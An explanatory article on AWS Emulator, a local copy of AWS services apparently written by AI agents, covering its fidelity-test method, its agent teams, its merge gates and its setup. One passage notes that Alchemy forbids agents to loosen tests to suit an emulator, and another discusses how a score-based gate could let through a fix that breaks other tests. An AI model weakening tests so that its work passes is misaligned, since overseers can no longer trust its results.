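# AWS Emulator: a local copy of Amazon's cloud services written by AI agents

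## What AWS Emulator is and why developers want a local copy of the cloud

AWS Emulator is a free program that imitates the cloud services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's business of renting out computing and storage over the internet. Developers run it on their own computers to test their software before running it on the real cloud. When AWS released it on 11 November 2026, Matthew Goldberg, the AWS engineer who started the project, announced in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (2026) that AI agents had written the whole program and that the team "hasn't written or reviewed any of the code".

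On 16 November, the technology site TechRadar ran Cawley's *A new AWS emulator has been built entirely by AI agents* (2026) under the tagline "Host your own AWS". The tagline oversells the program, which is meant for trying out software and is not a substitute for the cloud. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Launches AI-Built Emulator for Local Cloud Application Testing* (2026), AWS warns that the emulator does not reproduce the security controls of a production system.

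### Cloud services and APIs

A cloud service is a computing resource that a company runs in its data centres and rents to customers over the internet. AWS has more than 200 of them. Two of the oldest are Simple Storage Service (S3), which stores files, and Simple Queue Service (SQS), which holds messages from one program until another program is ready for them.

For example, a small shop might print posters from customers' photographs. When a customer uploads a picture and places an order, the shop's website stores the picture in S3 and adds a job to an SQS queue, specifying the file and the print size. A second program, the worker, gets the next job from SQS, fetches the picture from S3, sends it to the printer, charges the customer and deletes the job from the queue. If a thousand orders arrive in an hour, the queue gets longer and the website keeps running.

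The shop's two programs contain no part of S3 or SQS and use them by sending requests over the network and getting replies. A service's API (application programming interface) is the set of requests it accepts and the replies it gives. In SQS, the SendMessage request adds a job to the queue, ReceiveMessage returns one, and DeleteMessage removes it.

Programs go wrong over an API's behaviour more than its names, which are easy to get right. When a worker receives a message, SQS keeps the message but hides it from other readers for a period called the visibility timeout, which is 30 seconds by default. If the worker crashes, the message becomes visible again and another worker can pick it up, so the shop loses no orders. But if a large poster takes 40 seconds to print, the message reappears after 30 seconds while the first worker is still busy, a second worker receives it, and the customer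 pays for two posters.

To find that fault before a customer does, a developer can put one job in the queue, start two workers, make the first one slow, and count the posters.

### What it costs to test on the real cloud

The obvious place to run this test is AWS. The developer needs an AWS account with a means of payment, a queue, a place in S3 for the pictures, and secret keys that let the test program use them. The build server that reruns the tests after every change needs keys too. Every request crosses the internet, AWS charges for what the test uses, and somebody has to delete whatever the test leaves behind. This is a nuisance with two simple services. It is worse with services that take minutes to start or charge by the hour, and worse still when a team runs hundreds of tests many times a day.

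Developers have long complained about this. AWSInsider (2017) quoted a commenter on the Hacker News forum: "Having to deploy to test is cumbersome". The commenter also thought that paying for every test creates stress and discourages people from testing in small steps. That seems a more serious problem than the bill itself, because a developer who rarely tests has more changes to search through when something breaks.

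Testing on real AWS also requires access keys, and anyone who steals them can do whatever they permit in the shop's account. In *AWS Emulator, hands-on*, patricet (2026), a developer who tried the emulator in its first week, counted among its main benefits that local tests need no real AWS credentials on laptops or build servers, so there are fewer secrets to leak.

A local copy of the cloud makes tests cheap and quick enough for developers to run without hesitation. Testing AI-written code in the real cloud is still possible, and Amazon's own agents ran tests against real AWS to build the emulator. Some launch coverage exaggerated the difficulty, including *Amazon's open-source AWS Emulator lets developers validate their code locally* (Wheatley, 2026), which said that delay and cost are making such testing "all but impossible."

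### Stubs, mocks and emulators

Programmers have long had ways to test without the real service. The crudest is a stub, a stand-in that accepts the right requests and gives a fixed reply. A stub for SQS might return the same print job every time the worker requests one. A mock gives replies that the developer has prepared for particular requests. It often records the calls too, so a test can check whether the worker requested the job's deletion.

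Antithesis' *Better together* (2026), a post from a company that sells software testing, says many people use these words almost interchangeably, and that "mock" can mean anything from a few canned replies to what programmers call a fake, which tries to imitate the service's behaviour.

A stub will not catch the worker that posts twice, because it has no clock and does not hide a message from other workers once one has taken it. A mock could hand out the job a second time, but only if the developer had prepared that reply, and a developer who had thought of it would probably have fixed the worker already. Antithesis makes the general point that a home-made approximation tests the developer's own assumptions about how the service behaves.

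An emulator is a program that answers the same requests as another system and imitates its behaviour. An emulated SQS keeps an actual queue. It hides a received message, runs a timer, and makes the message visible again when the time is up, even if the developer didn't expect it to. The only change the shop's programs need is a new address for their requests. AWS used nearly the same example to explain the appeal of its emulator in its weekly news roundup of 16 November, saying that developers can learn more about an application from a second delivery of one message than from a demonstration in which everything goes right.

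However, a test run on an emulator may fail because of a fault in the emulator rather than in the shop's code, or pass because the emulator accepts something AWS would reject. Antithesis raises this doubt about other companies' emulators and says AWS Emulator "conclusively" solves it. That claim is hard to reconcile with its admission in the same post that the program does not yet fully emulate all of AWS's services. Antithesis also sells a product that works alongside the emulator. Dobler reported in *AWS veröffentlicht einen Emulator für lokale Cloud-Tests* (2026) that the program passed 56 percent of its own tests at launch. patricet found that the figure was 69.4 percent five days later.

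### What AWS released

AWS describes the program on GitHub as "a local emulator of the AWS APIs". A program can send its requests to an address on the developer's own machine instead of to Amazon. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) lists the emulator as generally available, meaning a finished release rather than a preview, with documented limits that include how it handles permissions and its storage of data in memory.

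According to Amazon, AWS Emulator covers more than 200 services and more than 400 API models (Sivasubramanian, 2026, *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*). An API model is a machine-readable description of a service's operations, with their inputs, outputs and errors. AWS publishes these models in its own format, Smithy. The service count measures only breadth, since many of a listed service's operations may be missing or behave differently from the original. EconoTimes noted at launch that coverage varies by service.

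The emulator costs nothing, and a developer needs no AWS account to run it.

AWS put the source code on GitHub under CC0, a Creative Commons legal text that owners use to give up their copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone may copy, change or sell the code, or build it into a commercial product, without asking or crediting Amazon. Most open-source licences require at least that the copyright notice stay in place. CC0 does not waive patent or trademark rights, so a company that sold a modified version could not assume it had the right to call it AWS Emulator.

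### Why Amazon released it now

A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human direction. Amazon's Kiro and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. If a developer asks an agent to add gift cards to the poster shop, it edits the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass.

In explaining the release, Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president in charge of agentic AI, writes that agents now produce code far faster than any team can check it in production. An agent that needs one minute to write a change and ten minutes to try it out in the cloud spends most of its time waiting. An agent also has to make errors to learn from them, which is risky in an account that holds customers' data.

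Makers of competing emulators make the same argument. Advertising a webinar in June, LocalStack (2026) said that an agent can write a description of a whole cloud set-up in seconds, but that testing it usually means deploying it to a real account, which is slow. Floci, a free emulator, is marketed as a cloud that coding agents "can't break". All of these companies gain if developers believe them, but the argument holds up reasonably well. patricet, who tested the emulator as a user, also concluded that an agent can create things, wreck them and start over, because each running copy has its own keys and data.

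Sivasubramanian's account of an earlier project explains why Amazon did not build such a program years ago. About twenty years ago, he worked on Alf, an internal Amazon service that lets many computers agree on which of them may use a shared resource at a given moment. Alf's most important faults appeared only when events happened in a particular order, which the engineers could not produce on demand on real machines. So they ran Alf's servers and a simulated network inside a single program, and dropped messages or caused failures whenever they liked. That removed most of these faults before Alf ran on real servers. Tests in a real environment then found different problems, which Sivasubramanian says is to be expected of any simulation.

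A small team could build that copy by hand because it needed a test environment for only one system. An application on AWS today may call any of more than 200 services, and it needs a test environment for each one it uses. Sivasubramanian estimates that building all of these environments by hand would take years of engineering.

Coding agents both caused the rush and supplied the cheap labour that made a remedy affordable. The cheap labour probably explains more about the timing, because developers had wanted a local AWS for at least nine years. As late as September 2025, AWS was meeting that demand with another company's product, by adding LocalStack to its tools for the code editor VS Code (AWS, 2025).

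### What "no human wrote or reviewed it" covers

Amazon claims that autonomous agents wrote the emulator's code. Goldberg says that they wrote every line, that the team reviewed none of it, and that thousands of agents continue to write tests and to find and fix faults without human review. Sivasubramanian also says that agents wrote and tested the code.

The only evidence for all of this is Amazon's own account. Anyone can read the published source code and judge its quality, but the code doesn't show whether an engineer reviewed it before release. "No human review" means that only automated tools checked the code.

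AI agents wrote AWS Emulator but did not design it, though some of the press overstated their role. Wheatley, for example, reported Goldberg as saying that agents had "designed and written" the entire service. People built the agents that built the emulator, as the title of Goldberg's post suggests. Goldberg got the idea from an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic had agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Goldberg decided that the agents should work from AWS's published API models and check their work against the AWS cloud. The agents didn't need to invent a queue service or decide how its visibility timeout should work, because Amazon had already done that.

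Goldberg also wrote the instructions. His first prompt to Kiro had three short steps, and the last told the agent to build an implementation that works in memory. A human therefore made that design decision. The released program still keeps its data in memory, which InfoQ lists as one of its limits.

That first prompt produced only a passable version of SQS. Goldberg then refined it and had Kiro build the rest of AWS over a weekend. On Monday the team began testing its own software with the result, which still had obvious gaps. Making it fit for customers took what Goldberg calls "serious engineering effort", which went into guardrails, the rules and automatic checks that limit what the agents can do. He compares the guardrails to the outlines in a colouring book, which the engineers drew and the agents filled in. The engineers say they never reviewed what the agents wrote.

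## How a specification and a working original let agents build a service

Goldberg's first experiment with Kiro tested the hypothesis that agents can build a system unaided if they have a precise specification and a working original to compare their version with. Programmers call the original a reference implementation, a system whose behaviour counts as correct. If the specification is vague, anyone can run the original to see what it does. Goldberg realised that Amazon's API models could serve as the specification and its live cloud as the original.

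### The C compiler that suggested the idea

The C language has a published standard and several mature compilers, of which GCC is the best-known free one. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents running the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new C compiler from scratch in early 2026. Carlini wanted it to be able to build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had no internet access. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in model fees.

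Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended. An agent picked a task, left a small text file to show the others it was taken, did the work and merged the result into the shared code. No agent was in charge. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests, because agents with faulty tests will solve the wrong problem.

At first the tests also made it easy to divide the work, since each agent could pick a different failing test. Compiling the kernel was harder to divide because it is one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes.

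Carlini used GCC to help the agents make progress again. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test program could compile some of those files with GCC too, to narrow the search. Each agent could now work on a different bug in different files.

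The finished compiler built a working Linux kernel for three families of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites. But it had plenty of faults:

- It could not produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Linux allows 32 kilobytes for that stage and the agents' version came to more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC instead.
- Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
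- It failed to build some projects.
- Its output ran less efficiently with every optimisation switched on than GCC's did with every optimisation switched off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had also produced a compiler that passed large test suites. That compiler could not compile any large real project, so anyone judging it by test results alone would have greatly overestimated it.

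The experiment supports Goldberg's hypothesis only in part. GCC helped the agents find faults, but they started with good test suites that Carlini had found. Goldberg asked more of Kiro, which also had to write the tests.

### What an API model contains and what it leaves out

AWS began publishing its API models in June 2025 and updates them daily. AWS (2025) says it uses the same definitions for its live services, and suggests mock testing as one use for them. Amazon has used these Smithy models since 2018 to generate the libraries and command-line tools that customers use to reach AWS.

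When AWS announced the models, it used RunInstances as an example. This is the request that starts virtual computers in its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) service. The model includes the operation's input, output and errors, a description in English, and a sample request for one small machine with a particular disk and network. Other parts of a model cover how a program proves its identity and how it must encode its requests.

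From the specification, a code generator can produce a program that accepts every valid RunInstances request, rejects one with a missing field, and returns a reply of the right form, but that program would be an elaborate stub. The sample request in the published extract has an empty reply.

The structured part of a model contains little about timing or side effects. In SQS, for example, the request to receive a message has an optional field called VisibilityTimeout, which takes a whole number. Only the accompanying English explains what the number does. According to AWS's reference text for the field, *visibilityTimeout*, it sets how many seconds a received message stays hidden from later requests. Side effects can also cross from one service to another. The poster shop could set S3 to add a job to the queue whenever a picture arrives, but the form of an upload request and its reply would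 not show that this happens.

Mazhar, Alam and colleagues measured the effect of such gaps in *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators* by sending the same requests to real cloud services and to two existing emulators, Microsoft's Azurite and the independent LocalStack. The replies or results differed for 94 of the 255 operations they tested. In one case, Azurite stored a file from a badly formed web address that the real service rejected. Some differences were ordinary bugs, but others came from incomplete specifications or from behaviour that no specification covered. Microsoft's specification for its file storage service limited the values of only 63 of 107 parameters, and those limits covered data types, ranges and defaults, not behaviour.

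A language model has an advantage over a code generator here because it can also read the English. Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, a year before Amazon's release. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write an emulator directly from AWS's documentation. The emulator matched AWS on only 3 of 12 short sequences of requests. Among other errors, it would delete a private network that still had an internet gateway attached, which AWS refuses to do.

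In a second version, the model first had to describe each resource as a set of states, with the conditions for moving from one to another. That version matched AWS in 11 of the 12 sequences, so good documentation seems to contain much of what an emulator needs, though 12 sequences is a tiny sample. Where the documentation is thin, Bhatnagar and colleagues fill in the missing behaviour by comparing the emulator with the real cloud. They are also exploring other sources, such as material on the cloud providers' programming libraries.

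### Three instructions to Kiro

Goldberg's prompt made the real cloud part of the work from the start. It had three steps:

1. Write tests that use the AWS Command Line Interface (CLI).
2. Correct the tests until they pass on real AWS.
3. Build a version that works in memory and passes the same tests.

The CLI is a program that turns typed commands into API requests. It suits this job well because Amazon generates it from the API models, so its commands follow the specification closely. A developer can also send the same command to AWS or to an emulator by changing the address.

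When a test fails, a programmer normally has to work out whether the program or the test is wrong. Goldberg's order of work removes most of that doubt. In the second step, the agent runs the test on AWS itself, which is correct by definition, so a failure means the agent must change the test. By the third step, the test has passed on AWS, so the agent must change the emulator if the test fails there. The project calls these tests, which are scripted uses of a service, fidelity tests.

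Goldberg did not expect the prompt to work, but Kiro took only 15 minutes to build a version of SQS that Goldberg judged passable, and a weekend to build the rest. SQS was an easy place to start because it has only a couple of dozen operations, whereas Bhatnagar and colleagues count 571 in EC2.

### One test from first draft to working emulator

Sivasubramanian gives the SQS visibility timeout as an example of what a fidelity test might check. With the CLI, such a test could look like this:

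```
aws sqs send-message    --queue-url $QUEUE --message-body "print poster 17"
aws sqs receive-message --queue-url $QUEUE --visibility-timeout 2
aws sqs receive-message --queue-url $QUEUE
sleep 3
aws sqs receive-message --queue-url $QUEUE
```

The first command puts a print job in the queue. The second receives it and hides it for two seconds, so the test doesn't have to wait the default 30. The third immediately tries to receive it again. The last command tries again after a three-second pause.

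Suppose the agent that drafts this test has the wrong idea of SQS and believes that receiving a message removes it from the queue, as in many simpler queues. It will expect the last command to return nothing. An agent with the same wrong idea might build the emulator's queue as a plain list and take each message off the list when a program receives it. The results would be:

| Request | Draft test expects | Real AWS returns | First emulator returns |
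|---|---|---|---|
| First receive | the job | the job | the job |
| Second receive, at once | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Third receive, after three seconds | nothing | the job | nothing |

The draft test and the first emulator agree on every line, but both are wrong. If the agent could compare only these two, it would find no error. The shop's developer would then use an emulator in which a slow worker never causes a second poster.

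The agent has to run the draft test on real AWS first, where it fails because the job comes back. The agent then corrects the test's last step to expect the job instead of nothing. The emulator fails the corrected test, so the agent has to replace the plain list with a queue that keeps received messages and hides them until a timer runs out. Checking the tests against real AWS is the method's main strength, and it matters more when one AI model writes both the tests and the code, since the same misunderstanding can easily end up in both.

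Even the corrected test does not quite match how SQS behaves. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, the service does not absolutely guarantee that a message stays hidden for the whole period. It delivers each message at least once and may occasionally deliver one twice within the timeout. On real AWS, the second receive will therefore nearly always return nothing, but it could return the message again. An emulator built to pass this test would hide messages more reliably than SQS does, so a worker that mishandles a rare early duplicate could pass every local test and still print two posters in production.

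The test also covers only one of many rules. AWS lets a program extend the timeout while it works, but only up to 12 hours after it first received the message. A standard queue can have about 120,000 messages received and not yet deleted. Beyond that, an ordinary receive request returns an error, while a request set to wait for new messages returns none. The two-second test would not show whether an emulator follows any of these rules. Agents can easily write tests that would, but running them on real AWS takes time and money. Checking the 12-hour limit would take half a day, and checking the queue limit would take about 120,000 messages.

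Alchemy, a company that makes tools for setting up cloud resources, describes nearly the same method as Amazon's in *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* (August 2026). Alchemy already had thousands of tests that its agents had written and run on live AWS. It ran them on a copy of the free emulator Floci and had agents repair whatever failed. The tests had come to cover error codes missing from AWS's documentation and other oddities that a reader of the specification would not find.

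One test checked that a function could start sending its reply before it had finished running. The test passed on AWS but failed on Floci, which held the reply until the function finished, so the agents changed their copy of Floci. Alchemy forbids its agents to loosen a test to suit the emulator, because the tests would then no longer match how AWS behaves. In August the company reported 396 passing tests across about 39 services. These are its own figures, and its agents started from an emulator that people had already built, so this is weaker evidence than a service built from scratch would be. It still suggests that the method works for firms without access to Amazon's internal code.

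### Why Amazon could not do this by hand

The simulation that Sivasubramanian helped build for Alf had a similar purpose. Alf's servers use Paxos, a method that lets a group of machines agree on a single value even if some fail. Alf had to give correct answers even when tens of thousands of computers requested access to shared resources at once and tried to renew it while parts of the network were cut off. The engineers could test it by causing random failures on many real machines, but this was expensive and rarely produced the same failure twice.

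Wheatley says that building the simulation took several months of manual work. The engineers also described the system mathematically, using techniques such as the specification language TLA+, and found many more faults that way.

Alf's engineers ran the real Alf code and imitated only what lay around it. A developer who uses AWS Emulator likewise runs the shop's real worker against an imitation of the cloud, but a cloud has much more to imitate than a network. A network can deliver a message, delay it or lose it, and a few engineers can write all that down from their own knowledge. Each AWS service has its own rules, and Amazon's manual for EC2 alone runs to more than 4,000 pages. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that more than 800 people had contributed to LocalStack over ten years, and that by 2025 it covered 95 services, many of them only partly.

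Alf's engineers could control the order of events, which let them study a failure that might occur once a year on real machines. An agent that copies the live cloud by testing AWS as a customer lacks that control and cannot make Amazon's servers fail at a chosen moment. Its tests presumably record mostly how AWS behaves when nothing is going wrong inside it.

### Software that has no original

The method needs a working original to copy, which most software projects lack. It should suit jobs such as moving an old program to a new language, where the new program's output can be checked against the old one's. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, draws this lesson from a generally favorable review of Carlini's compiler by Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language. Willison interprets the review to mean that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming work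 for AI, and that software design matters more as AI takes over writing code.

If the poster shop decides to sell gift cards, an agent can write the code and the tests in an afternoon. But when a customer returns a poster bought half with a gift card and half with a bank card, the shop could refund the money in several ways. An agent could write a test for any of them, and there is no existing shop to check the tests against, so somebody has to decide how the refund should work.

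## How the agents find faults, fix them and get changes accepted

Amazon replaced Goldberg's single prompt with three teams of agents for the version of the emulator that customers got. According to Radar Digital's *AWS Emulator* (2026), the first team writes tests and confirms them on real AWS, the second runs the same tests on the emulator to find differences, and the third changes the code. Each change must pass a series of automatic checks, called merge gates, before it joins the main version of the program.

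The poster shop's slow worker can avoid printing a poster twice by sending SQS a ChangeMessageVisibility request for more time. SQS counts the new timeout from the moment of that request. Suppose a hypothetical fault made the emulator count it from the moment the worker received the job. If the worker asked for a new 30-second timeout at second 20, the job would become available again at second 50 on AWS, but at second 30 on the emulator. The developer would see two posters and look for a bug in the worker, although the fault was in the emulator.

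### Writing the tests

The first team starts from the API models and uses its access to real AWS to produce fidelity tests that have already passed there. Sivasubramanian describes these tests as end-to-end customer scenarios, so a test usually makes several requests in a row. *AWS Emulator 讓測試更快，但不會替你證明「像 AWS」*, by the developer ryanvale (2026), describes a typical test as a script that creates a resource, writes data to it, reads the data back and deletes everything. Radar Digital reports Goldberg's estimate that there are tens of thousands of tests.

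For the request that extends a timeout, an agent might write this:

```
aws sqs send-message --queue-url $QUEUE --message-body "print poster 18"
HANDLE=$(aws sqs receive-message --queue-url $QUEUE \
  --visibility-timeout 10 \
  --query 'Messages[0].ReceiptHandle' --output text)
sleep 6
aws sqs change-message-visibility --queue-url $QUEUE \
  --receipt-handle "$HANDLE" --visibility-timeout 10
sleep 6
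aws sqs receive-message --queue-url $QUEUE
sleep 6
aws sqs receive-message --queue-url $QUEUE
```

The script receives a job from SQS and hides it for ten seconds. SQS issues a code called a handle with each received message, and a program must quote it to change how long that message stays hidden. At about second 6, the script asks SQS to hide the job for ten seconds from that point, so on AWS the job stays hidden until about second 16. The script looks for the job at second 12, when AWS should return nothing, and again at second 18, when AWS should return the job.

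Scenarios can go much further than this. Alchemy, whose agents use a similar method, has two kinds of test. One kind creates a resource, checks by a separate request to AWS that it exists, changes it, deletes it and confirms that it is gone. The other deploys a small function to the cloud that stores a file in S3 or sends a message to SQS, as a real application would. The separate check is useful because an emulator could reply "deleted" to every request without deleting anything, and a test that looked only at the replies would pass.

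### Finding and grouping the failures

The second team takes the confirmed tests and the current emulator and produces a list of issues. According to ryanvale, the comparison covers the status code for each request (the three-digit number that marks a web reply as a success or an error), the content of the reply, and any error code and message. It also covers the resources and data that the scenario creates. The comparison has to leave out values that can't match, such as the new identifier AWS gives every message.

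In the invented case, the emulator returns the job at second 12, when AWS returned nothing. It then hides the job for the default 30 seconds, as it does whenever it hands one to a reader, so it returns nothing to the last request at second 18, when AWS returned the job. The timeout looks too short in the first failure and too long in the second, but the same mistake causes both. Other tests that extend a timeout would probably fail too.

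The second team groups failures that are likely to share a cause and passes them on as one issue instead of a dozen. Otherwise, a dozen agents could attempt the same repair, as happened with the agents that built Anthropic's C compiler.

The grouping is a guess, since nobody has found the cause yet, but wrong guesses shouldn't do much damage. If one group contains two separate faults, repairing the first leaves some tests failing, and the next run reports them again. If one fault ends up in two groups, two agents do the same work.

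Alchemy says another advantage of starting from failed tests is that each fault "arrives with its own reproduction", because the failing script triggers the fault every time. Without such a script, a programmer might spend a day trying to reproduce a fault that a customer had described only as the shop sometimes printing two posters.

### Changing the code

An agent on the third team gets an issue, the failing tests and the source code. It has to find the root cause and then edit the code.

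Suppose the emulator stores only the time when a worker first received each message, and adds the timeout to that time to decide when the message should reappear. The agent can discover this by running the script and following the ChangeMessageVisibility request through the code. The quickest repair is to overwrite the stored time with the time of the new request. The message then stays hidden until second 16, and the failing test passes.

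But SQS also lets programs look up when a message was first received. After the quick repair, the emulator would return the time of the latest extension instead. The agent has fixed one feature but broken another, which programmers call a regression.

Goldberg admits to swearing at AI agents often this year, and blames their errors on incompetence rather than disobedience. The merge gates fit that explanation, because they seem designed to catch unintentional mistakes like this one.

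### The merge gates

A change has to compile, follow the project's coding rules, pass a security check and not reduce the emulator's fidelity. If it fails any of these checks, it goes back to the agents to be corrected.

**Compilation.** A compiler must be able to turn the edited code into a working program. A misspelled name or missing bracket is enough to fail this check. It is quick, so it makes sense to run it first.

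**Coding rules** govern how the code is written and organised, and a working change can still break them. For example, a project might require every service to read the time from one shared clock. A repair that read the computer's clock directly would fail this gate and go back to the agent.

Accounts of this second gate differ. Radar Digital lists the checks as build, quality, security and compatibility, while ryanvale lists build, review, security and fidelity. "Quality" and "review" are probably two names for the same gate, but a quality check could be a simple program that searches for forbidden patterns, whereas a review normally means that someone reads the change. People can't be doing that, because Goldberg says that the team reviewed none of the code. The word "review" suggests that another AI agent could be reading the changes, but ryanvale doesn't say who or what does it. This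 matters for the quick repair, because a pattern search would let it through, while an agent that read the change might check what else uses the stored time.

Neither account explains what the security check consists of. Software companies commonly scan new code for risky patterns, such as building a system command from text that a stranger has sent. They also compare the outside libraries a program uses with lists of known vulnerabilities. If the agent had added an outside timer library with a published security hole, the change would fail this check. A third common check looks for passwords and keys left in the files, which would be useful here because the first team works with real AWS accounts and Amazon publishes the tests.

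The check covers only the emulator's own code. Radar Digital notes that AWS's documentation still rules out using the emulator to test an application's security.

The last gate, **no regression in fidelity**, runs fidelity tests on the edited emulator. The quick repair should fail here if a test checks SQS's record of when a message was first received, because that test would pass before the change and fail after it.

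Whether a repair is accepted depends on how Amazon defines a regression. If the rule is only that the fidelity score, the share of tests passed, must not fall, a repair that fixes one test and breaks another gets through because the score stays the same. A stricter rule, that no test that used to pass may now fail, would stop that repair. The stricter rule is closer to what programmers usually mean by "no regression", but it's unclear from the published accounts which one Amazon uses.

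The score also changes for reasons unrelated to the code change under review. If an emulator passes 60 of 100 tests and the first team adds 20 harder ones, of which the emulator passes five, the score drops from 60 percent to 54 percent even though the code is the same. A useful gate therefore has to compare the old and new versions on the same tests.

Under the stricter rule, the change is rejected and the agent tries again. It adds a second stored time to each message, for when the message should reappear, and leaves the first unchanged. The new version passes all four gates and is merged into the main program. On its next run, the second team finds that the tests pass, and the issue is closed.

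The quick repair had another flaw. If every extension overwrites the stored time, SQS's 12-hour limit on hiding a message restarts each time, and a stuck worker could keep a job hidden for ever. The gates would probably not detect this, because testing for it would take so long.

With tens of thousands of tests and thousands of fixes a day, running every test on every change would mean tens of millions of runs a day, and even the short example script spends 18 seconds waiting. Carlini's agents at Anthropic had a fast option that ran a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell which of those tests its change had broken. Different agents got different samples, so together they covered all the tests. Amazon could do something similar, or run only the SQS tests when a change affects only SQS. Either approach would save a lot of time but could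 miss faults that only the skipped tests would catch.

### How many agents and how many fixes

Goldberg writes of "thousands of autonomous agents" that write tests, find issues and fix code. Radar Digital reports Goldberg as saying that hundreds of agents work at the same time and can resolve thousands of problems a day. Amazon's figures may be consistent, since the second counts only agents working at the same time.

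The most likely explanation for the two figures is that Amazon has started thousands of agents in total and has hundreds running at any moment, though Amazon doesn't say so. An agent of this kind is usually a session that ends when its task is done, and the next task gets a new session. The C compiler project could also be counted as either 16 agents or nearly 2,000 sessions.

If 300 agents fixed 3,000 issues a day, each would fix ten, or about one every two and a half hours, which is a believable pace. Kiro built its first version of SQS in much less time than that.

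The total is harder to reconcile with the emulator's progress after launch. By patricet's figures, the fidelity score rose by about 13 points in the first five days. If there were 30,000 tests throughout, about 3,900 more of them passed at the end than at the start, or fewer than 800 a day. Grouping should make the number of issues fixed each day lower than the number of newly passing tests, since one repair can make several tests pass. But the first team keeps adding tests, many of which presumably fail at first, and this hides part of the gain. The public releases may also lag behind the agents' work. Still, "thousands a day" looks more like the system's peak rate than its average for that week.

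Users did see quick results. Between two of patricet's test runs, the emulator's version of ElastiCache, the AWS service that keeps frequently used data in memory, gained a working Redis engine. Redis is one of the most widely used programs for that job. A gain of 13 points in five days is very fast, however many repairs it took.

Amazon does not appear to have disclosed which AI models the three teams use, what the teams cost to run or how many people look after them. Goldberg began with Kiro, but that doesn't identify the model, because a coding agent is a tool built around a model and its maker can change the model. The cost matters most to anyone who wants to copy the method. Carlini published the model, the number of sessions and the bill for the compiler, so another team can estimate the cost of a similar project, but nobody can do that for AWS Emulator. An estimate would have to include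 the model fees, the real AWS resources that the first team uses, the computers that run the tests and the salaries of the engineers who, in Radar Digital's account, define the specifications, rules and checks.

Amazon promised posts on the agents' workflow, how it measures fidelity, and security, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The security post would be the most useful because little is known about the security gate.

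### What outsiders can inspect

The public GitHub repository holds the fidelity tests as well as the source code, so anyone with an AWS account can check the first team's work by running a test on the real cloud to see whether it passes. patricet thinks trust in the program rests on this public test suite and the scores that come with every release, not on who wrote the code.

The repository also has a folder for open faults, `issues/things-that-do-not-work`, and one for repaired faults, `issues/things-that-now-work`. A developer at the poster shop could search the first folder for ChangeMessageVisibility before spending an afternoon debugging a duplicate poster. Finding nothing there would not prove that the request works, because the agents can list only the faults their tests have found. ryanvale adds that the scores and known gaps apply to one version and one set of tests, so a developer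 should check again after each update.

Keeping fault records in ordinary folders in the repository suits agents well, because an agent that copies the repository also gets the list of faults, and one change can contain both the fix and the updated list. Most projects on GitHub instead record faults in the site's issue tracker, which is separate from the code.

The commit history lists accepted changes, each with a date and a description. Outsiders could use it to count the repairs made in a day and test Amazon's figure, but only if AWS publishes the changes one at a time. Companies that develop software in private often copy it to GitHub in batches, so a single entry may cover hundreds of repairs.

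Even a complete history would leave out the changes that failed at a gate, since those never join the main program, so it would not show how often changes are rejected. If one change in three failed the fidelity gate, that would mean the agents often break things and depend heavily on the tests, while a rate of one in a thousand would mean either that the agents are very careful or that the gate is too easy to pass.

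## How the emulator runs on a developer's computer

Developers receive the agents' work as a single program called `aws-emulator`, which is written in the programming language Rust and runs in the background.

### Installing and starting it

On Linux, a developer installs the emulator from an RPM or Debian package, the two usual formats for Linux software. AWS directs macOS and Windows users to Docker, according to EconoTimes. Docker runs programs in containers, which are closed-off Linux environments with their own files. AWS publishes no container image, so these users build one from a short recipe, according to *The Cloud Now Fits On Your Hard Drive* (Hermes, 2026). An AI agent apparently wrote that post, since its author claims to run "on a box in a house". But the post's port number, file path and account number match those in *Testing Terraform with AWS Emulator* (Solovei, 2026), a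 first-hand trial from the day after the launch.

Solovei used two Docker commands:

```
docker build -t aws-emulator .
docker run --rm -d -p 9297:9297 aws-emulator -a off
```

The first command builds the image, which took up 1.24 gigabytes. The second starts the emulator and connects port 9297 on the laptop, a numbered channel for network connections, to the same port in the container. The `-a off` at the end makes the emulator accept requests without a valid signature. The emulator was ready about nine milliseconds after it started, according to the timestamps in its start-up log.

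When it starts, the emulator creates a folder named after its port, `~/.aws/emulator/9297/`, for its settings, access keys and security certificate. The keys begin with the word EMULATOR, so nobody should mistake them for real ones. Everything a developer creates belongs to a single made-up account, number 000000000000.

AWS tools use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and normally trust a server only if a recognised authority has issued its certificate. The emulator issues its own certificate, so the developer must either tell each tool to trust it or switch off the check. Solovei switched off the check, which is reasonable on a laptop, but it must stay on in the shop's live configuration.

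The emulator also reports usage and errors to AWS unless the developer sets `EMULATOR_TELEMETRY=off`. According to EconoTimes, AWS states in its documentation that these reports don't include code, credentials, personal data or the contents of requests and replies.

### One request from start to finish

An endpoint is the web address at which a service accepts requests. The AWS CLI normally picks the right one by itself, but a developer can override it with the option `--endpoint-url`. The example in AWS's *Using endpoints in the Amazon CLI* lists the user's S3 buckets, the named containers in which S3 keeps files, from a local address. With the emulator's address filled in, the command is:

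```
aws s3 ls --endpoint-url https://127.0.0.1:9297
```

Every computer uses the address 127.0.0.1 for itself, so the request never leaves the laptop.

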